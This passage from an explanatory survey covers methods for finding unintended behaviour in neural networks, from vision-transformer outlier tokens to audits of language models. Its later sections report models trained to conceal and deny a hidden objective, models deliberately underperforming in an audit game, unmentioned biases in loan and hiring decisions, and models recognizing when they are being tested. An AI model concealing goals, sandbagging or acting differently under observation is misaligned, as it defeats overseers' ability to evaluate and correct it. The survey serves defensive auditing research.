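Shi and colleagues blame the combination of labels that describe only the whole image and attention that connects all patches. Limiting attention to small windows raised the rate from 50.1% to 59.8% in a smaller transformer, while accuracy fell from 72.3% to 63.9%. This is reasonable evidence that global attention contributes. The evidence about labels is weaker, because they tested the effect of labels by enlarging the patches, which changed what each token represents but not the labels.

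*Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues, 2026) reassessed the original account across architectures and found that it does not apply everywhere. The paper confirmed the main probing results for the largest DINOv2 model. But it also found outliers in small versions of OpenCLIP and DeiT-III and none in the small and base versions of DINOv2, so size alone does not determine whether they occur. Some bright spots in attention maps corresponded to tokens without large norms.

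Transformers that reduce their resolution in stages behaved differently again. In one of these, PVT, outliers were worse than ordinary tokens for predicting the category (63.5% against 69.3%) but perfect for predicting their own position. Outliers that always occur in the same place could easily get a perfect score, so the result need not mean that they store detailed spatial information. Baxevanakis and colleagues could test registers only on DINOv2, because no other model in their study had a published version with registers. Their results show that some transformers lack the problem, but don't show whether registers would help all the others. They consider the cause of the outliers an open question.

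Designers have adopted registers anyway. According to *Registers Matter for Pixel-Space Diffusion Transformers* (2026), the developers of DINOv3 chose them after comparing two alternatives. *ViT-5* (2026) includes four registers in every version of a new vision transformer.

### Attention sinks in language models

Language models also give some tokens, usually the first in a text, far more attention than their content seems to justify. Researchers call these tokens attention sinks. A likely reason is softmax, the function that turns attention scores into weights. The weights must add up to 1, so a part of the network with nothing to contribute must still assign attention to some token.

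Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, proved that softmax attention needs a sink to solve a simple task. The network must output the average of the earlier tokens when a trigger appears, and zero otherwise. A single softmax layer can do this with very small error only if it puts nearly all its attention on the starting token whenever there is no trigger. ReLU attention, whose weights can all be zero, solves the task without a sink. In larger models, *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that sinks disappeared when a learned gate could switch off the attention output.

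Designers can also train a model with a dedicated token to serve as the attention sink. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023) describes a small language model that was trained this way and concentrated its attention on that token.

*Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, treats outlier patches as the same kind of phenomenon. Softmax can explain why a network needs somewhere to direct unused attention, but not why the outliers contain so much information about the image. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) concluded that registers act as fixed biases, the same for every image. Lappe and Giese offer a way to reconcile these findings. In the largest DINOv2 model, the register with the highest norm looked almost identical for all images because a few huge numbers dominated it. The network scales these numbers down before the next attention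 step, so the smaller, image-specific ones can still have an effect.

### How these cases differ from aliasing

| | Aliasing in classifiers | CycleGAN's hidden signal | Outlier tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known beforehand | The sampling theorem and its consequences for subsampling | A map cannot show every detail of a photograph | Softmax weights add up to 1 |
| What exposed it | Shifted copies of an image | A reconstruction that was too exact | Poor object discovery and spots in attention maps |
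| Main cause | Architecture, with an objective that does not correct it | Objective, with an architecture that has room for the signal | Probably both, in unknown proportions |

The theory of aliasing gives the frequency at which the false wave appears. CycleGAN's designers could have compared the information in maps and photographs and inferred that an exact reconstruction needs a hidden channel, but they could not have inferred what form the channel would take. The proof about softmax came more than two years after the discovery of outlier tokens, and it still does not predict which patches lose their content.

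The difference also affects how to test for such faults. Checkerboards appear even in untrained generators, so inspecting a network before training can reveal them. The same inspection would have missed DINOv2's outliers, which were absent for the first third of training, and the code that CycleGAN's generators developed by training together.

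## 2019 to 2026: Looking for unintended behavior without a sampling theorem

For most of what a network learns, there is no equation like the one that predicts aliasing. Nobody can calculate from a classifier's layers which clue it will use to recognize a horse, or from a language model's layers whether it will favor some loan applicants over others. But the work on sampling faults also relied on four moves that do not need the sampling theorem:

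- State a relation that should hold. A shifted photograph, for example, should keep its label.
- Measure departures from the relation, as consistency and EQ-T do.
- Subtract the expected content and aggregate what remains. Marra and colleagues did this when they averaged the residuals of 512 generated images.
- Intervene to find the cause. Odena and colleagues replaced the upsampling layers, and the checkerboards disappeared.

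Researchers have used all four on other learned behavior, from image classifiers that take shortcuts to language models with planted secrets.

### Horses recognized by a source tag

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs in 20 categories. One was a neural network, and the other was an older type based on Fisher vectors, which summarize the local features of an image. Both recognized horses very accurately.

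To see what each decision rested on, the researchers divided a classifier's output f(x) among the pixels of the photograph, so that the contributions R add up to the output:

Σ R_p = f(x).

In their heatmaps of the contributions, the neural network's were concentrated on the horse and rider, while the older classifier's were in the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures carry a tag naming their source. When they cut the tag out of a horse picture, the older classifier no longer recognized the horse, while the neural network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the older classifier's answer changed from car to horse. The test photographs carried the tag too, so relying on it raised the classifier's measured accuracy, much as recognizing JPEG marks did for detectors of generated images.

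People cannot inspect thousands of heatmaps one by one, so Lapuschkin and colleagues also grouped similar ones automatically. The horse pictures fell into four groups. In one, the older classifier relied on the horse and rider, and in another on hurdles and other riding equipment. In the last two, it relied on the source tag, with upright pictures in one group and wide pictures in the other.

The grouping also exposed a fault in the neural network that the researchers had missed when they looked through heatmaps for all 20 categories. The network recognized airplanes partly by the padding added to make each picture square. This padding was usually plain blue in the airplane photographs, and changing it strongly affected the network's output.

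Grouping only produces candidate faults. A person still has to decide that relying on a source tag is a fault, while relying on hurdles might be fair.

### Fifty networks with the same score

A shortcut found in one trained network may be missing from the next, even if both were trained the same way. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, Alexander D'Amour, Katherine Heller and colleagues at Google measured this by training 50 ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. Accuracy on the ordinary test photographs averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points.

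They then gave the networks stress tests, which check a requirement that the ordinary test leaves out. On heavily pixelated photographs, accuracy averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, more than twenty times that on the ordinary test. A network's accuracy on the ordinary test barely predicted its accuracy on pixelated photographs. On average, a pair of networks disagreed on 16% of the ordinary photographs and on 51% of those in ObjectNet, a collection of familiar objects in unusual positions and settings.

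A simple model of an epidemic shows how this can happen. Let β be the rate at which an infected person passes on the disease and D the number of days they stay infectious. Early on, the number of infections grows at the rate

β − 1/D.

With β = 0.3 and D = 10, this is 0.2 per day. With β = 0.7 and D = 2, it is also 0.2, so both versions fit the early case counts equally well. But the model gives the largest share of the population infected at any one time as

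1 − (1 + ln βD) / βD,

which is 30% for the first version and 4.5% for the second. The early data can't decide between them, just as the samples in a coarse grid can't show which of two waves the image contained. The outcome depends on the values from which the fitting started.

D'Amour and colleagues found the same in language models. They trained 100 versions of BERT, an early language model, to score how similar two sentences are. On the usual test, the scores' correlation with human ratings ranged only from 0.87 to 0.90. They then compared sentences such as "a doctor is walking" with the same sentences with "a man" or "a woman" as the subject. The correlation between a model's gender associations and the share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. Some models relied on gender far more than others, and the test scores did not show which ones.

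A designer can find the layers at risk of aliasing before training, but a tester has to examine each trained network to find a shortcut that depends on the random seed.

### Loan applications that differ in one sentence

For a language model that approves loans, one possible relation is that the decision should not change with the applicant's religion. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated the search for violations of such relations. A language model reads 30 applications and suggests attributes that might affect a decision. For each attribute, their program then writes two versions of each application, one with the attribute and one without, and compares the decisions.

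Language models can answer the same question differently from run to run, so some decisions flip by chance. The program therefore checks whether more flips go one way than the other. Suppose b applications succeed only with the attribute and c succeed only without it. If the attribute had no effect, the difference b − c would typically be about √(b + c) in size.

In one case, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often over 2,500 applications, a surplus of about 93 approvals. Even if 400 decisions had flipped, chance would typically produce a surplus of only about 20. The model cited religion in its written reasoning for only 12.4% of the decisions that flipped. Elsewhere it described the same debts as too high for one version of the applicant and acceptable for the other.

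Across seven models and three tasks (hiring, loans and university admissions), all the gender effects that the models did not mention favored women, and most were between 2 and 6 points. To test the method, the researchers instructed a model to apply 20 known biases in either direction, openly or secretly. The program found 85% of the secret biases and correctly set aside all the open ones.

However, the relation is easier to dispute than shift invariance. One model preferred applicants who spoke Spanish for a software job whose description mentioned no languages. Some employers would call this a bias and others a sensible preference, and Arcuschin and colleagues leave the decision to the user. The edits can also change more than the intended attribute, and an automatic check for this problem removed 42% of the candidate attributes.

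Some relations between a model's outputs follow from the rules of the task, so violations are harder to dispute. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) used such relations to test models whose answers nobody can check directly, as metamorphic testing had already done for ordinary software. They found a chess engine that gave opposite evaluations to equivalent positions. GPT-4 predicted that a sports record would improve and then get worse, which is impossible for a record.

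### Comparing two versions of a model

When developers update a model, they can use the old version's behavior as the baseline for the new one. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) used this comparison to measure the side effects of fine-tuning, or further training. One set of 30 questions, each in six wordings, tested whether a model declines money, access or influence that its task does not require. Another language model classified the answers.

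Kaplan first compared two independent sets of answers from each model, which should differ only by chance. The 95% interval wrongly excluded zero in 2 of 40 comparisons, as expected. Kaplan then created changes of known strength by fine-tuning Qwen3.5-9B on 6,000 medical questions and varying the share of answers that were subtly harmful. The table shows, in percentage points, how much less often the model gave the desired answer on the questions about money and influence than a version fine-tuned only on correct medical advice.

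| Share of harmful advice | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model reasons before answering | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Reasoning switched off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |

Tests with reasoning on would have shown no change in the model trained on 75% harmful advice. With reasoning off, the same weights gave the desired answer 30 points less often, and the model's internal activations also shifted steadily as the share of harmful advice rose. The model's written reasoning was about as acceptable as its answers, so it was apparently not hiding bad intentions behind good answers. Even meaningless filler in place of the reasoning seemed to hide about half as much of the change as the reasoning did, and Kaplan doesn't have a full explanation for this.

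Kaplan had to choose the questions in advance. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, instead looked for changes without deciding what to ask. A language model gives every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a score, called a logit, before turning the scores into probabilities. For a text x and a token v, they subtract the original model's score from the fine-tuned model's:

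Δ(v, x) = ℓ_fine-tuned(v, x) − ℓ_original(v, x).

They do this at the first 30 positions of about 1,000 ordinary web texts, keep the 100 tokens whose scores rose most at each position, and count how often each token is kept. After fine-tuning on documents about baking, for example, the score for "cake" may rise even in texts unrelated to cakes.

This closely resembles averaging the residuals of generated images, and both work because the trace is present nearly everywhere. A behavior that appears only in rare situations is much harder to find by averaging. If it affects a share p of the texts, its average effect shrinks in proportion to p, while random variation shrinks only with the square root of the number of texts. Finding a behavior limited to one text in a thousand would therefore take about a million times as many texts as finding one that affects them all. Choosing the right texts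 helps, since Kocher and colleagues found some changes only with Spanish or multilingual texts.

Other methods compare the versions' answers or their internal features. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) had a language model describe the differences, which worked about as well as a method that needs access to the network's internal values. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) lists hypotheses about a changed model, for instance that it more often picks an option without giving a reason. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) compares internal features. In a check like Kaplan's, the method reported no clear difference between two identical copies of a model.

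### A preference that passes through numbers

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues described a side effect that few people would have thought to test for. Nief, Fu and colleagues explain the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). A "teacher" model is told to love cats and then continues lists of random three-digit numbers. A filter removes every continuation that contains anything except numbers and separators. A "student" model that has never seen the instruction trains on the remaining lists. When asked for its favorite animal, the student names cats more often than before training.

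Cloud and colleagues called this subliminal learning. They found it when teacher and student shared a base model, but not between models with independent starting weights. They argue that training a student to imitate the teacher's output moves the student's weights in the teacher's direction. If both started from the same weights, this also changes behavior that the training data do not mention. A person reading the data would see nothing unusual, as with the photograph that CycleGAN hid inside a map.

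Nief and colleagues intervened to find where the effect arises. They used LoRA, a common method that leaves the original weights W₀ alone and trains a small addition:

W = W₀ + (α/r) · BA,

where B and A are narrow matrices, the rank r sets their width, and α scales the addition. The preference passed on best at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights.

It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation. In one test, the student named wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. After training, it named them in 50.4% of its answers with the system prompt used in training and 12.9% with no system prompt. The usual system prompt begins by telling the model it is Qwen. For cats and eagles, switching on the trained addition only at the word "Qwen" produced most of the effect, while switching it on everywhere except that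 word produced almost none.

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found a counterexample to Nief and colleagues' conclusion that subliminal learning is a fragile product of LoRA. In Pythia-160M, a much smaller model, students also picked up the teacher's animal preference when the researchers trained all the weights, and even when teacher and student did not share starting weights. The researchers trained many students under varied settings and counted those that named the teacher's animal with a higher probability than any student trained on neutral numbers.

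| Teacher and student | Students above all neutral ones | Median gain of these students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architectures | 14% | 2.5 points |

All of these shares are far above chance. A shared base model therefore makes the effect much stronger but is not necessary. Nief and colleagues may still be right about the larger models they tested, but LoRA cannot be the general cause.

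Tang and colleagues also tested what carries the preference. They counted how often the teacher began a list with each number, then built new lists by drawing numbers at random with the same frequencies. These lists still passed on 40% to 92% of the preference in the Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in another family, OLMo. For Pythia, counting the numbers could therefore have revealed that the data were unusual, but not that they concerned an animal.

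### Audits for a hidden objective

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether people could uncover a language model's hidden objective without knowing what to look for. They trained the model to seek high scores from reward models, the programs that grade a model's answers during training. The model learned 52 invented claims about what reward models score highly, such as recipes with chocolate, even when it does not belong in the dish. Further training taught it to conceal the objective.

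Four teams then investigated the model. Three had access to its weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model questions and did not find it. This suggests that access matters, but the evidence is weak because only one team had restricted access. The successful teams had both the weights and the data, so the result does not show which they needed. The work was slow, since Kocher and colleagues note that teams spent tens of researcher-hours on it.

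Kocher and colleagues later applied their method to a public copy of this model. In a single pass, without any questions about reward models, the method found tokens related to at least a third of the 52 claims. "Chocolate" was among the top ten, and several forms of "AI" ranked higher, which hinted at the common theme. But the method requires the original model for comparison, and an auditor still has to investigate the words it lists.

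Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models for *AuditBench* to measure success rates on more than one model. The models covered 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering the user or secretly favoring a country. The researchers varied how the models learned each behavior and how the models learned to deny it. An AI agent investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools and could make ten guesses per investigation.

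With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of its investigations. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by having another model write the openings of many texts, which the target then continued outside the usual chat format. Tools that read or changed the target's internal values did worse, and one meant to make the target more honest lowered success to 22.3%.

Success also depended heavily on how the models had learned the behavior. The best tool succeeded in more than 80% of investigations when they had learned it from documents describing it. The tool brought only modest gains when they had learned it from example conversations, and these gains largely disappeared after the stronger kind of training to deny the behavior.

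Kocher and colleagues describe a less successful audit, a game with five models, two of which deliberately did badly on certain tasks. The auditors had to identify those models and tasks, but they classified only one of the five models correctly.

### Where the comparison with sampling breaks down

Researchers who study honesty in neural networks lack three things that aliasing researchers have: an exact theory, an easy test that needs no labels, and a known normal case to compare against.

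Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, explain that researchers lack examples that they can confidently label as honest or deceptive, which they need to measure a detector's error rate. Labeling is difficult because whether a false statement is strategic deception depends on what the system believes and what it is trying to achieve. A model that has learned to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may only be carrying out a trained response, and a model playing a liar in a story may only be following instructions. Smith and colleagues suggest making small changes to the situation and checking how the behavior changes, which would help to separate these explanations. They also think the facts may not always settle what a current language model believes or intends.

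Without a sampling theorem, researchers looking for unintended behavior can easily find what they expect. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research on AI "scheming" (covertly pursuing unintended goals) with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. Those attempts looked successful until the psychologist Herbert Terrace recorded every session with a chimpanzee called Nim, analyzed the recordings and found that the trainers had been prompting Nim's signs without realizing it. Summerfield and colleagues still consider the risk of scheming serious enough to study, but they recommend control conditions and a clearly stated alternative explanation. In the work on spectra, the spectra of real photographs served as such a control.

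Checking whether a language model's answers agree is the easiest way to test it, but this misses too many errors. Zhang (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, varied financial questions in ten ways and found that 60% of wrong answers were highly consistent. (This is Xiang Zhang, a third researcher of that name.) In more than three quarters of these cases, the model gave the same wrong answer every time, so checking for agreement would miss nearly half of all its errors. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026), a medical study, found that more consistent models were more vulnerable to certain mistakes, even among models with similar benchmark results.

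Consistency is still some evidence that a model is right. In 8,000 runs of AI agents, *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) found that all four models tested were right more often on tasks where they behaved consistently, though on the hardest tasks the pattern reversed for three of them. Ganesh and Shokri (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, conclude that methods for detecting false statements detect inconsistency instead. Checking whether an answer changes can therefore give good evidence of a fault but only weak evidence that there is none, especially where the model is least reliable.

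A language model may also recognize that it is being tested, which was never a problem for the shift test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained a linear classifier on the internal values of six models, and in all six it separated test prompts from ordinary ones better than chance. If the models act on this information, a test could understate or overstate how often they misbehave. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that a model may behave well because it is being watched, or badly because it recognizes that a simulated action has no consequences.

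The evidence on how much this matters is mixed. In Kaplan's study, the questions that looked most like tests revealed as much change as the others. But Kaplan reports that an outside evaluator declined to assess one model's alignment because the model seemed to recognize the tests.

### Does the method still find a useful share?

There is still a case for using these checks, because exact theory never prompted people to look for these failures. Nobody heeded the 1992 warning for a quarter of a century, and researchers found CycleGAN's hidden signal and DINOv2's outlier tokens because they noticed odd results. Simple comparisons also exposed the source tag, the blue padding and the effect of religion on loans, which were real faults that nobody had planted.

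Most of the success rates, however, come from planted faults. The agent in *AuditBench* was working from the information that every model had a hidden fault. According to Kocher and colleagues, earlier researchers argued that narrowly fine-tuned models are unrealistically easy to detect, and the drop in success after a different kind of training supports this. A fault that develops gradually throughout training may leave a much weaker trace. Nobody has a complete list of the unplanned faults in any large model, so the share that these methods find is unknown.

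The checks are therefore worth running, because an intervention can confirm a fault they reveal, whatever the overall success rate. But a clean result does not rule out faults the way the proof for an alias-free network does, since that proof covers every image and every setting of the weights. As a more modest substitute, Kaplan calculates how large a change each comparison could have missed. With reasoning on, 30 questions about money and influence were enough to detect a change of about 3 percentage points four times out of five. With reasoning off, the change had to be about 6.5 to 8 points for the same detection rate, and halving that limit would take four times as many questions.
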